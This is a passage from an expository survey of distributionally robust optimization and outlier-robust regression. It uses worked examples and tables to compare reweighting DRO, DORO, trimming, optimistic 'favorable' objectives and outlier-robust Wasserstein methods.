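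| Four small ones, the rest 0 | About 5 higher | Correct for those inputs | Largest-change Wasserstein and ℓ1 LAD, with elastic net and Lasso comparable |

Chen and Paschalidis conclude that Wasserstein DRO is better than all competing methods when the user picks the right distance. The right distance depends on whether many inputs matter or only a few, which the user may not know. They report that the wrong choice can lead to an enormous error in the coefficients.

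The third setting gives the clearest evidence about the effect of the loss. Its outliers have nearly ordinary inputs, with a variance of 1.25 instead of 1, so they are in effect label outliers. The methods with absolute loss consistently predicted better than those with squared loss. The two best methods are the same in practice, since their objectives differ only by the constant r.

None of the settings contains an outlier like (20, −20). When only the inputs are abnormal, the simulation draws each target from the true model at those inputs. Such a point is unusual but correct, and it helps to estimate the coefficients because it lies far from the rest. This may be why squared loss did well in those settings, though Chen and Paschalidis attribute its success to the moderate noise in the targets, which makes the absolute loss less useful.

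In the first setting the outliers push the coefficients up, so a penalty that shrinks the coefficients undoes some of the error, as it did for the outlier at (20, 200). At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5 and a typical correlation of 0.24, σ is about 7.5, so the outliers' targets are about 37 too high. The 20 inputs of an outlier are each about 5, so a model can fit these targets by raising every coefficient by about 0.37, from 0.5 to 0.87.

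In the same setting, Chen and Paschalidis report that both kinds of penalised LAD, and Wasserstein DRO with the largest-change distance, drove every coefficient to zero in most cases. The resulting model makes the same prediction for every input. They explain that the absolute loss is small compared with the norm of the coefficients, so the penalty dominates.

Their search range for the penalty may have caused much of this. With an ℓ1 penalty, a coefficient can be nonzero only if r is below the average size of its input. For the ten clean points above, that size was 1, and so was the threshold. In the first setting, the average size is about 2. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5, the published formula for the search range gives a minimum r of about 8, so the methods with an ℓ1 penalty would have kept every coefficient at zero.

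The Euclidean Wasserstein penalty, r·√(‖β‖² + 1), has no such threshold, because it is flat at zero and barely pulls on very small coefficients. At the true coefficients, its pull is only 9% weaker than that of the ordinary ℓ2 penalty. Chen and Paschalidis attribute the method's large advantage over ℓ2 LAD to the finite transport cost of changing a target, which they say lets it tolerate normal variation in the targets. A more direct explanation seems to be that the two penalties behave differently near zero and the search range consisted of heavy penalties.

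### Detecting the outliers

A fitted model can also identify outliers by flagging every point whose residual exceeds some multiple of the standard deviation of all the residuals. The 2018 article tests this on 60 points with 30 inputs each, where 20% or 30% of the points are tightly clustered label outliers whose targets lie 3σ, 4σ or 5σ off the true plane. It measures success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random outlier has a larger residual than a random clean point, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

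In Chen and Paschalidis's plots, Wasserstein DRO has a higher AUC than ℓ1 LAD and three forms of M-estimation in every case. They also find that the AUC of Wasserstein DRO changes little with r, while that of ℓ1 LAD drops sharply away from the best setting. The comparison across r is uneven, because the same r penalises LAD about five times as heavily. At the true coefficients, which are 30 values of 0.5, the ℓ1 penalty is 15r and the Euclidean Wasserstein penalty is 2.9r.

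*A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach for Outlier Detection*, a related conference paper by Chen and Paschalidis, uses 300 training points and 30 inputs, again with every true coefficient at 0.5, and averages over 500 repetitions. The table shows its results for total error, the sum of the errors in the coefficients, when 30% of the points are label outliers. Talwar's method is a form of M-estimation that ignores residuals beyond a cut-off.

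| Inputs of the outliers | Distance off the plane | Wasserstein DRO | ℓ1 LAD | Huber | Talwar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread like the clean ones | 3σ | 0.87 | 1.81 | 2.18 | 2.16 |
| Spread like the clean ones | 5σ | 0.90 | 2.46 | 3.41 | 3.38 |
| Clustered at the centre | 3σ | 0.69 | 1.45 | 5.46 | 4.87 |
| Clustered at the centre | 5σ | 0.69 | 1.50 | 8.77 | 7.76 |
| Clustered at a random place | 3σ | 0.92 | 1.42 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
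| Clustered at a random place | 5σ | 1.08 | 1.87 | 2.73 | 2.73 |

LAD and Wasserstein DRO share the absolute loss, so the large gap between them must come from the penalty. The noise has a standard deviation of 5 and each input one of 4, so least squares on 300 clean points would have a standard error of about 0.076 per coefficient and an expected total error of about 1.8. Wasserstein DRO does better than that with 30% of its data corrupted, which perfect resistance to outliers could not achieve by itself. The penalty must therefore also be removing ordinary sampling noise, so the size of the gap does not show how much it protects against outliers.

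It can do so because the true coefficients are all equal. Among all lists of coefficients with the same sum, the one with equal entries has the smallest Euclidean length, so a Euclidean penalty pulls unequal estimates towards one another, which is the right correction here. An ℓ1 penalty does not have this effect, because for positive coefficients it depends only on their sum. If the true coefficients had very different sizes, the Euclidean penalty would have less of an advantage and might do harm.

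The rows with a central cluster show the contribution of the loss more clearly. At 5σ, the Huber method has an error of 8.77, compared with 1.50 for ℓ1 LAD. Part of this gap may come from the ℓ1 penalty, which M-estimation didn't have, but sampling noise can't account for an error as large as 8.77. Chen and Paschalidis attribute the error to the M-estimation procedure, which starts from a fit such as least squares and repeatedly reweights the points by their residuals. If outliers distort the first fit, the procedure may give them too much weight and the clean points too little.

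In the 2020 monograph, Chen and Paschalidis also applied the method to real CT scans. Using cleaned records of 88,566 scans, they selected inputs with the Lasso, fitted the radiation dose with Euclidean Wasserstein DRO and flagged scans whose dose differed significantly from the prediction. A human expert then reviewed 200 cases. Wasserstein DRO flagged 91% of the true outliers and correctly passed 85% of the normal scans, while least squares flagged 36% and passed 95%.

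Some of that difference reflects where the thresholds fell. The percentages imply that Wasserstein DRO flagged about 100 of the 200 cases and least squares about 39, and with a lower threshold least squares would have caught more. It is fairer to compare the 40 most extreme scans under each method. All 40 were real outliers under Wasserstein DRO, and 33 were under least squares. This is good evidence that the complete method works better than least squares on these records, but the study did not include plain LAD, so the absolute loss alone might have done as well.

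### What the guarantee covers

Chen and Paschalidis also prove a bound on the error for new data. Suppose no data point is larger than S in the chosen norm, and the dual norm of (−β, 1) is at most B for every model under consideration. Then, with probability at least 1 − γ, the fitted model satisfies

E|y − β·x| ≤ average training loss + 2BS/√n + BS·√(8·log(2/γ)/n)

The last two terms allow for the chance that the sample was unrepresentative, and they shrink as n grows. Reducing them to a tenth of BS with 95% confidence takes about 5,500 training points.

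The expectation on the left is over new draws from the distribution that produced the training data. If a share η of that distribution is outliers, the bound applies to the average error on clean points and outliers together. Because losses are never negative, the clean error is at most the right-hand side divided by 1 − η. But the right-hand side includes the training loss on the outliers, so it can be lower for a worse model. If nine in ten points are at (1, 2) and the rest are at (20, −20), the average training loss is 2.7 for a slope of −1 and 6 for a slope of 2. In a large sample the bound is therefore lower for the slope of −1, even though its error on clean points is 3 and the slope of 2 fits them exactly.

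The radius r does not appear in the bound, which holds for any model whose coefficients stay within the limit B, including one trained with r = 0. The bound therefore does not depend on the worst case over the ball. A large r may help indirectly by keeping the coefficients small enough for a lower B. Outliers weaken the bound because S must be at least as large as the most extreme point that could occur.

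A separate result gives an upper bound on the distance between the fitted and the true coefficients. In the 2018 article, Chen and Paschalidis describe this bound as shrinking in proportion to 1/n. That would be remarkably fast, since the errors of standard estimates shrink only like 1/√n even on clean data. In the 2020 monograph, they replace it with a bound that does not shrink to zero however large the sample becomes because, they explain, the average absolute residual is above zero even at the true coefficients.

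## Why can assuming the worst make bad data more harmful?

Reweighting DRO trains a model mostly on the points it predicts worst, which often include contaminated ones. It can multiply a contaminated point's weight several times, and the model may then fit the clean data worse than one trained by ordinary empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Wasserstein DRO with the absolute loss gives such a point the same weight as ERM does.

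### From a tenth of the data to half the weight

In the earlier label outlier example, nine correct targets are 2, one wrong target is 100, and the model predicts the same constant c for every input. ERM with the squared loss sets c to the mean, 11.8.

Now minimise the CVaR at a worst share of one fifth, which here is the average of the two largest losses. While c is below 51, the wrong target has the largest loss and one of the correct targets has the next largest, so the objective is

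½ · (100 − c)² + ½ · (c − 2)²

The objective falls until c reaches 51, then rises again because the correct targets have the largest losses above that point. The best prediction is 51, halfway between the correct value and the wrong one. Its squared error on each correct target is 2,401, compared with 96 for the mean. Trimming instead removes the point with the largest loss, and the best prediction is then 2.

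Under CVaR with a worst share α, the adversary can multiply the weight of any point by up to 1/α. If the wrong points have the largest losses, their share of the total weight can rise from η to η/α, or from 10% to 50% in this example. If α were one half, their share would rise only to 20%, and the prediction would be 21.6.

With the absolute loss, ERM predicts 2, and so does CVaR as long as the worst share is above 20%. Below 20%, the adversary can put more than half of the weight on the wrong target, and the prediction jumps to 51. A user who chose the absolute loss because it resists label outliers can therefore lose that resistance by optimising for the worst case.

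Smoother divergences have a milder effect. In a χ² ball of modest radius r, the adversary multiplies the weight of the i-th point by

1 + √r · (ℓᵢ − mean loss) / (standard deviation of the losses)

When one point in ten has a high loss and the other nine share the same lower loss, the high loss is always three standard deviations above the mean. With r = 0.25, the weight of the wrong target therefore grows by a factor of 2.5, and the prediction is 26.5. Methods that never assume the strict worst case can also have this problem. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) proposes a smooth method related to DRO that is merely averse to uncertainty about the distribution, and acknowledges that the method still tends to overemphasise outliers during training.

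### A steeper loss

Reweighting the training examples has the same effect as changing the loss function. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that a model trained with f-divergence DRO also solves an ERM problem with a "steeper" loss, at least in the sense that the gradients of both objectives are zero at that model. The steeper loss has the original slope multiplied by a factor that never decreases as the loss grows. The result covers any model with a single numerical output, including a deep neural network.

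In the χ² example, the factor at the solution is about 0.625 + 0.00035·t², where t is the residual. The steeper loss is then

0.625·t² + 0.00017·t⁴

and ERM with this loss also predicts 26.5. The fourth-power term supplies three quarters of the wrong target's pull. Reweighting DRO thus does the opposite of the Huber loss, which caps the slope.

For regression, Hu and colleagues conclude that the steeper loss may well protect against a change in the population but can make training extremely sensitive to outliers. They advise users to make sure the data contain none.

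Their conclusion about classification is more negative. Classifiers are usually judged by their error rate, which counts every mistake equally, so the adversary can't single out the worst ones. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate therefore also has the lowest worst-case error rate, unless the worst case is already 100%. Training on a steeper loss then makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers without making its error rate more robust.

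Hu and colleagues compared reweighting DRO with ERM on eight data sets, using linear classifiers and a Kullback–Leibler ball with r = 0.5. They grouped four of the data sets in two different ways, which made twelve comparisons. DRO had a higher average error rate than ERM in all twelve. Under the most harmful change in the proportions of the groups, DRO had a lower error rate than ERM in only two cases. They suggest that outliers may be the reason, but they did not test this by removing any.

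Their remedy is to let the adversary reweight only whole groups, which the user has to define. A wrong point in a group of 500 cannot gain weight unless the other 499 do too. This version had the lowest error under changed proportions in eleven of the twelve cases and roughly tied with ERM in the other. However, its average error was usually higher than ERM's, and it offers less protection if most of the wrong points fall in one group.

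### Removing outliers and putting them back

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested whether outliers cause this problem. They used COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training points. The task is binary classification, so a wrong label can't be arbitrarily far from the true one, as it can in regression. They trained a small neural network with each of ERM, CVaR and χ²-DRO, and measured its test accuracy overall and on the worst of four overlapping groups defined by race and sex.

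On the original data, both DRO methods were less accurate than ERM by both measures, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The training loss was fairly steady, which suggests that the optimiser was not the cause.

They then removed 1,000 suspected outliers in five rounds, each time training a new network with ERM and deleting the 200 points with the highest loss. On the remaining 4,049 points, both DRO methods became stable and did better than ERM. Finally, they flipped 20% of the labels in this cleaned set. ERM's accuracy fell slightly, while the DRO methods' accuracy fell sharply and became unstable again.

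However, a point with a high loss may be a correct record of a rare case. Reoffending is hard to predict, and a defendant who looks low-risk but reoffends will have a high loss even if every entry in the record is accurate. The deleted points made up a fifth of the training set and probably included many such people. They might also have included members of a small group for whom the model made poor predictions, whom reweighting DRO is supposed to help.

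Zhai (2025) raises the objection in *Contextures*, a thesis that returns to these experiments, and answers it with the flipped labels. Those labels are certainly wrong, and adding them was enough to bring the instability back. This is good evidence that label errors can cause the instability, but weaker evidence that they caused it in the original data, because correct but unpredictable records could have had the same effect. The adversary uses only the losses, so it treats both kinds of record the same way when their losses are equal.

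Later work found that giving difficult points extra weight can help if that weight is limited. In *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues (2023) reweight the points at each training step by a rule derived from Kullback–Leibler DRO, but clip the weights so that no point can dominate. This improved on standard training by 1.94% on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and by 1.01% on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark. They report that clipping improved the results considerably. They designed clipping for accidental outliers, not ones planted by an attacker, and they criticise the removal of high-loss points for wasting data.

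### Networks that fit every point

In some large networks, reweighting has almost no effect on the final model. Zhai proves this for regression with the squared loss, starting with a linear model that has more input features than training points. Each step of gradient descent changes the coefficients by a weighted sum of the training inputs. If no training input is a linear combination of the others, gradient descent can reach only one set of coefficients that fits every target exactly. The weights therefore change the steps that training takes but not the final coefficients.

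The same holds approximately for very wide neural networks, which under the theorem's conditions behave almost like linear models during training. ERM and reweighting DRO then produce nearly the same predictions, because both fit every training point, including the wrong ones. A penalty on the parameters makes a substantial difference only if it is strong enough to keep the training loss well above zero.

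The proof requires each point's weight to settle at a value above zero. CVaR may break this condition, since it gives no weight to points outside the share with the highest losses. The proof also does not apply to the COMPAS network, because some of its training points still had high losses after ERM. Reweighting is most likely to amplify the influence of outliers when a model is too small, or too strongly regularised, to fit every training point.

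### The order of moves

Extra weight on the target of 100 is a mistake if that target is a typing error, because the model will never have to predict such a value. The extra weight may be justified if the target is a correct record from a minority, because that minority may be larger in the population where the model is used. The table gives the mean squared error of three predictions in three possible populations.

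| Prediction | Every target is 2 | One target in ten is 100 | Half of the targets are 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (one point trimmed) | 0 | 960 | 4,802 |
| 11.8 (ERM) | 96 | 864 | 3,938 |
| 51 (CVaR, worst fifth) | 2,401 | 2,401 | 2,401 |

Each of the three predictions is better than the other two in one of the populations. The training data are the same in every case, so the user cannot choose between the predictions without knowing something about where the data came from.

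Blanchet and colleagues frame this in terms of the order of moves in a game between a statistician and nature. In DRO, nature moves second and chooses the population after seeing the model, so the objective is a minimum of a maximum.

With contaminated training data, nature corrupts the sample before the statistician sees it and chooses a model. The game is now a maximum over contaminations of a minimum over estimators, which is easier for the statistician, who can respond to the corruption. In the example, nine targets agree and one is far away, which suggests that the distant one was corrupted.

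Blanchet and colleagues argue that the statistician can therefore afford to be optimistic. They describe robust statistics as a search for the most favourable correction of the data:

min over θ of [ min over Q in R of E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)] ]

R is a "rectification set" of distributions that the clean data might plausibly have had. The only formal difference from DRO is that the inner maximum has become a minimum.

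The timing argument makes this objective reasonable but does not prove it right. A statistician who moves second wants to minimise the loss on the clean distribution but still does not know which member of R that is. Choosing the one that the model fits best is a guess that clean data are easier to fit than corrupted data. That is often true when the errors are random, but an attacker can plant points that a wrong model fits very well.

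### Trimming as a best case

Several established methods of robust statistics are special cases of the optimistic objective. In *Distributionally Favorable Optimization*, Jiang and Xie consider all weights qᵢ that sum to 1 and lie between 0 and 1/k, where k is a whole number no larger than n. For a given model, the most favourable choice puts weight 1/k on each of the k smallest losses and none on the others. With the squared loss, this gives least trimmed squares, a regression method that leaves out the n − k points with the largest squared residuals.

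The worst case over the same set puts weight 1/k on each of the k largest losses, and the resulting objective is CVaR. For the ten targets and k = 2, minimising the worst case gives a prediction of 51, and minimising the best case gives 2. With k = 9, the predictions are 12.9 and 2. So the harm in the earlier example comes from maximising the loss over the set of distributions, not from the set itself.

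LAD regression also has an optimistic form. Blanchet and colleagues recount a result of Jiang and Xie that starts from a weighted sum of squared residuals,

w₁·t₁² + … + wₙ·tₙ²

where the weights are positive and 1/w₁ + … + 1/wₙ = n². They need not add up to 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at least (|t₁| + … + |tₙ|)²/n², which is the square of the average absolute residual. The best weights reach this value, so minimising over both the weights and the model gives LAD regression, or the median if the model is a constant. For residuals of size 2, 1, 1, 2 and 20, the best weights are 0.52, 1.04, 1.04, 0.52 and 0.052. The resistance of the absolute loss to label outliers is thus equivalent to a squared loss with weights that shrink as the residuals grow.

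Jiang and Xie obtain two other estimators in this way. The Huber-skip estimator caps each squared residual at a fixed limit H, so a distant point adds a constant to the objective and does not influence the fit. Winsorised regression takes its cap from the data, using the k-th smallest squared residual. In both cases the set of distributions has to change with the model, which makes the connection less informative than the one for trimming.

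Their main concern, however, is decisions that become extremely costly in certain scenarios, such as when a warehouse cannot meet demand. They think outliers caused by faulty measurement are easy to detect before the analysis. This is too optimistic if an attacker has designed the bad points to escape simple checks. The equivalences hold whatever causes the large losses.

In *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) criticise the sets in that work as artificial and designed to reproduce known estimators. Their estimator moves suspected outliers back towards the other points instead of removing them. It limits the average cost of the moves, as a Wasserstein ball does, but the cost grows more slowly than the distance moved.

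Suppose the method measures each move by the square root of its distance. Moving one point by 100 then counts as 10, while moving a hundred points by 1 each counts as 100, so the corrections with the smallest totals move a few points a long way. With squared distance, the first plan would count as 10,000 and the second would still count as 100. In a simulated regression using squared distance, the method moved clean and corrupted points towards each other and produced the wrong line, whatever the limit on the total. An optimistic objective therefore also needs a set that suits the kind of contamination.

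In the ten-point example with the absolute loss, moving the wrong target from 100 to 2 has a transport cost of √98, or about 0.99 when averaged over the ten points. With a budget exactly equal to that average, 2 is the only prediction whose loss falls to zero. With a budget of 7, the loss is zero for every prediction from 2 to 51, so minimising the objective does not determine which of them is selected.

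The budget can be set by cross-validation, although the held-out data may also contain outliers. In a test on volatility surfaces, which summarise the prices of financial options, the method's surfaces were 30.4% smoother than those of the baseline methods, and their average percentage error was 6.3% lower.

### What optimism leaves unguarded

When the set contains the distribution the model will face, the worst-case loss in DRO is an upper limit on the real loss, but the best-case loss is only a lower limit. In the example, trimming one point gives the prediction of 2 a best-case loss of zero. If the value of 100 was genuine and one future target in ten is like it, the real loss is 960, as the table shows.

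A set that is too large can also favour a bad model. With k = 1, the best case puts all the weight on a single point, so a prediction of 100 has the same zero loss as a prediction of 2.

Some optimistic estimators do have a guarantee, but it depends on restricting the set. Blanchet and colleagues, in their comparison of DRO with robust statistics, give one for estimating a mean. The rectification set contains only "resilient" distributions, whose mean barely changes if someone removes a small share of the probability. (The ten targets fail this test, because removing one of them moves the mean from 11.8 to 2.) If the clean distribution has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, then with high probability the error is at most a constant times

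σ · [ η·√log(1/η) + √((m + log(1/γ))/n) ]

Here σ measures the spread of the clean data, m is the number of dimensions, and γ controls the probability of failure. The second term shrinks as the sample grows, but the first does not, and no estimator can avoid an error of that order. The result is for estimating means, so it does not cover regression or neural networks.

Optimism can also make the computation harder. The maximum of several convex functions is convex, but their minimum usually is not, so an optimistic objective can have several local minima. For the ten targets, the Huber-skip estimator with H = 100 has a total loss of 100 at a prediction of 2 and 900 at a prediction of 100. Both are local minima, and gradient descent that starts near 100 will stay there. If it starts from the CVaR prediction of 51, every loss is at the limit, so the gradient is zero and the prediction can't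 move.

Jiang and Xie (2024), in *On Tractability, Complexity, and Mixed-Integer Convex Programming Representability of Distributionally Favorable Optimization*, study which of these problems can be handled by software for mixed-integer convex programming, which combines convex optimisation with yes-or-no choices. Trimming involves one such choice for each point, whether to keep it or leave it out. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to leave 50 points out of 1,000. A solver need not check them all, but its running time can still rise quickly with the size of the data.

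An optimistic fit also does not protect against overfitting or later changes in the population. Jiang and Xie therefore add a worst case back to their objective, but warn that its ambiguity set should not be too large. The DORO algorithm of Zhai and colleagues likewise sets aside the highest losses, then applies reweighting DRO to the rest.

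## Can one objective handle both bad training data and later change?

One objective can handle both problems if it uses the best case for which training points are genuine and the worst case for future data. Several methods attempt this, and some have proofs that the error stays bounded when a fraction η of the training data is arbitrary. The methods discount suspect points in different ways, and a few give moderate outliers more weight than ordinary training does.

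### Dropping the highest losses first

DORO, the method of Zhai and colleagues, trims the data and then applies reweighting DRO to what is left:

min over θ of min over P′ of [ max over Q with D(Q, P′) ≤ r of E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)] ]

Here P′ is any distribution that could remain after removing a share η of the training data. For a given model, the best P′ leaves out the points with the highest losses.

The algorithm trains on small random batches of the data. For each batch, it computes each point's loss, drops the fraction η of points with the largest losses, finds the worst-case weights for the remaining points, and takes one gradient step on the reweighted loss.

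In the earlier example with nine targets of 2 and one of 100, CVaR with a worst share of one fifth predicted 51. DORO with the same worst share and η = 0.1 predicts 2, whatever prediction it starts from. It also handles the leverage outlier at (20, −20). Starting from a slope of −1, DORO drops a clean point, as trimming did. But CVaR then puts all its weight on other clean points, which now have the highest losses, and they pull the slope up to 2. The worst-case step helps here only because the clean points are consistent with one another.

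The user has to choose η, and setting it too low can make the prediction worse than the plain mean. If two of the ten targets were 100 and DORO dropped only one, it would predict 51, while the plain mean would be 21.6. Zhai and colleagues therefore advise setting η no lower than the true fraction of outliers. It should be somewhat higher when batches are small. If 5% of the data is bad and the algorithm drops one point from every batch of 20, about a quarter of the batches will still contain an outlier.

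Zhai and colleagues prove a guarantee under Huber's mixture model, in which a fraction η of the training data is contaminated. If the average of ℓ²ᵏ on clean data is finite, where ℓ is the fitted model's loss, then the model's CVaR on clean data exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most a constant times η^(1 − 1/(2k)). For the χ² version, the exponent is ½ − 1/(2k), and k must be greater than 1. With k = 2, cutting the contamination from 16% to 1% divides the first bound by eight but only halves the second. No method can improve on these exponents under the same assumptions.

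The guarantee applies to the exact minimiser of the objective, which gradient steps may not find. Li and colleagues object that the algorithm itself has no error bound and that the theory does not reproduce the standard results of robust statistics when r = 0.

The experiments, from 2021, were all in classification. As well as COMPAS, they used CelebA, where the model must recognise blond hair in photographs, and CivilComments, where it must recognise toxic comments. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

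| Data set | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

Zhai and colleagues say that DORO consistently improved average accuracy as well, but on CelebA the average accuracy of the χ² version fell from 83.9% to 82.2%, a change within the margin of error. They also chose the final models by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, although reweighting DRO is meant for cases where nobody has such labels. They found no satisfactory way to choose a model without them.

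### A ball that ignores part of the data

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, change the distance instead. Their robust distance W^η(P̂, Q) is the smallest Wasserstein distance between the two distributions after someone has replaced a fraction η of one of them. In the ten-target example, the sample is at an ordinary order-1 distance of 9.8 from the clean distribution, in which every target is 2. With η = 0.1 the robust distance is zero, because replacing one target is enough to make the two match. The objective is

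min over θ of [ max over Q in G with W^η(P̂, Q) ≤ r of E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)] ]

G is a set of distributions with limited spread. Without this limit, the adversary could replace a fraction η of the sample with arbitrarily extreme points, and the worst-case loss would be infinite.

The version that Nietert and colleagues compute has two steps. The first estimates the centre of the clean data, z₀, by taking a trimmed mean of each coordinate. The second lets the adversary delete a fraction η of the sample and move the rest by r on average, provided that the mean squared distance from z₀ stays below σ². Duality again turns the worst case into a small minimisation:

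min over λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0 of { λ₁σ² + λ₂rᵖ + CVaR of max over z of [ ℓ(z) − λ₁‖z − z₀‖² − λ₂‖z − zᵢ‖ᵖ ] }

λ₂ is the price of moving a point, as in ordinary Wasserstein DRO, and λ₁ is a price for being far from the centre. The CVaR averages over the worst share 1 − η, because the adversary deletes the points that do the least damage. For a linear model with the absolute loss, the whole problem is convex and standard software can solve it.

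The adversary will usually delete clean points and keep the outliers, so the protection has to come from the limit on spread. The constant-prediction example shows how well this works with squared loss, η = 0.1, r = 0, z₀ = 2, σ = 5 and a tenth target of 2 + D. The adversary can raise the wrong target's weight from 1/10 to 1/9 by deleting a correct one, but the limit on spread caps that weight at 25/D². The best prediction is therefore 2 plus D times the smaller of 1/9 and 25/D².

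| Wrong target | ERM predicts | Outlier-robust version predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.5 | 2.56 |
| 17 | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| 100 | 11.8 | 2.26 |

The error is largest at D = 15, where the outlier is far enough away to do harm but close enough to keep its full weight. Up to that point, the method does slightly worse than ERM.

Li and colleagues prove that the objective becomes a variant of CVaR as r approaches zero, and conclude that it is not robust to outliers in the training data. Their version of the objective has no limit on spread. Removing that limit from the example gives a prediction of 12.9 for a wrong target of 100, which supports their criticism. With σ = 5, the criticism holds for moderate outliers but not for extreme ones.

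The guarantee concerns the excess loss, which is the fitted model's loss on clean data minus that of the best model. Let m be the number of inputs plus one for the target, and suppose the variance of the clean data is at most 1 in every direction. With an order-1 distance, the excess loss is at most a constant times

L · (r + √(m·η))

where L is the growth rate of the best model's loss. Nietert and colleagues also show that no method can do better in general than a bound of this order. The cases that prove it are regressions with many targets. With a single target the loss depends on the data only through one residual, and the bound improves to L · (r + √η), provided G limits the variance in every direction instead of the total spread. Computing this stronger version takes a more careful estimate of the centre, and its guarantee covers added points but not replaced ones.

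Li and colleagues criticise the dependence on dimension, which remains even with a single target because the required radius depends on dimension. For the guarantee to hold, r must be at least the distance between the clean sample and the distribution it came from, which in general shrinks only like n^(−1/m). In ten dimensions, halving that distance takes about a thousand times as much data. A radius of about 1/√n is enough for some well-behaved distributions, but users can rarely check whether their data come from one.

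To match the bound, users must also know the size of the small perturbations and either η or σ, each to within a constant factor. Overestimates also work but weaken the guarantee.

In their 2023 regression experiments, Nietert and colleagues used nine inputs and 10 to 100 training points. They added 0.1 to every target. In a tenth of the points, they also multiplied the inputs by 8 and the original target by −64, which creates leverage outliers that fit a model with the wrong sign. Their method had a low excess loss when the assumed fraction of outliers equalled the true fraction or was twice as large. They measured the loss on the clean version of the training sample, so the experiment tests resistance to corruption but not accuracy on new data.

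### Two tolerances in one set

*Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (Bennouna and Van Parys, 2022) builds an ambiguity set from two measures of distance between distributions. As Nietert and colleagues describe it, an f-divergence covers the statistical error of a finite sample and the Prokhorov distance covers outliers. Bennouna and Van Parys use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the f-divergence. Two distributions are close in Prokhorov distance if all but a small share of their mass can be matched within a short distance. If that short distance is zero, the condition becomes a limit on total variation. In 2023, Bennouna and Van Parys extended the approach to neural networks with Lucas.

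Nietert and colleagues call the model computationally efficient and statistically reliable. They add that its developers had not studied how it performs under Huber's mixture model or whether its error is the smallest possible.

As with the total variation ball described earlier, the adversary can use the tolerance meant for removing outliers to add more of them. Suppose targets must lie between 0 and 100. With a total variation tolerance of 0.1 and no other uncertainty, the adversary moves a tenth of the weight from the correct targets to 100, which doubles the share of the wrong target. The best prediction under squared loss becomes 21.6, compared with 11.8 for ERM. Li and colleagues warn that the f-divergence part may also amplify outliers.

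Another option is to let the adversary add or remove mass, subject to a penalty, as in unbalanced optimal transport. Wang, Shen and colleagues applied this idea to DRO in 2024 and added a second penalty that uses prior knowledge to give suspect points less weight. Li and colleagues report that this method did better than both ordinary and outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO in experiments with contaminated training data, but that it has no explicit bound on its error.

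### Estimating the clean objective

Li and colleagues (2025) put the clean distribution P at the centre of the ball, instead of the contaminated sample:

min over θ of [ max over Q with W(Q, P) ≤ r of E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)] ]

The learner has only a sample from P, corrupted under the replacement model. If r = 0, the task is ordinary robust regression, and if η = 0, it is ordinary Wasserstein DRO. Li and colleagues regard handling both cases as a basic requirement for any combined method, and argue that many earlier proposals fail in at least one of them.

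For a linear model with the absolute loss and fixed targets, the worst case is again the average loss, here on clean data, plus the penalty r·‖β‖∗. The attacker cannot affect the penalty, so the remaining task is to minimise the average clean loss using corrupted data. Li and colleagues do this by turning the problem into a series of mean estimates.

They use the fact that |t| is the largest value of a·t for a between −1 and 1. Each training point gets its own multiplier aᵢ, and its loss becomes aᵢ·(β·xᵢ − yᵢ). With the multipliers fixed, the slope of the average loss with respect to β is the average of the vectors aᵢxᵢ. Robust statistics has fast and accurate ways to estimate an average when some of the vectors are corrupt. The algorithm repeats four steps:

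1. Extrapolate the multipliers from their last two values.
2. Estimate the mean of the vectors aᵢxᵢ with a robust estimator.
3. Move β in the direction that lowers the estimated loss plus the penalty, without going far from its previous value.
4. Update every multiplier from the recorded data, including the corrupted points.

The algorithm ends by returning a weighted average of all the values of β. The fourth step can safely use corrupted points because each one affects only its own multiplier, which is bounded. The number of bad vectors in the second step therefore never grows between rounds.

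In the slope example with an outlier at (20, −20), if the current slope is 0 and the multipliers have settled, each clean point contributes −1 to the average and the outlier contributes 20. The ordinary average is 1.1, so ordinary training lowers the slope towards −1. A robust estimate of the average is close to −1, so the slope rises towards 2. This procedure can therefore resist a leverage outlier, which the absolute loss alone could not do.

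The guarantee assumes that the clean inputs have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. It allows any convex loss whose slope never exceeds some limit L. With high probability, the worst-case loss of the fitted model exceeds the best possible value by at most a constant times

σ · L · ‖β*‖ · √η

where β* is the best model and ‖β*‖ is its Euclidean length. The number of inputs does not appear in this error, but the required sample size grows slightly faster than in proportion to it. Cutting η from 4% to 1% halves the error. Collecting more data at the same η does not reduce it.

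The result excludes the squared loss, which has no maximum slope, and neural networks, whose loss is not a convex function of their parameters. The algorithm also needs an upper estimate of ‖β*‖ to set its step sizes. Li and colleagues' case for the algorithm is theoretical, so the size of the hidden constant matters. A bound proportional to √η gives little information about the error at 5% contamination unless the constant is known.

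### Judging distributions by their losses

Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, do without distances between data points. An integral probability metric compares two distributions by the largest difference between their averages over some set of functions. Here the functions are the losses of the candidate models, which is why the metric is "targeted". A distribution Q belongs to the ambiguity set if every candidate model θ′ satisfies

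E_Q[ℓ(θ′, z)] ≤ L̂(θ′) + r

where L̂(θ′) is an estimate of that model's loss on clean data. The set also limits the mean squared size of the data points.

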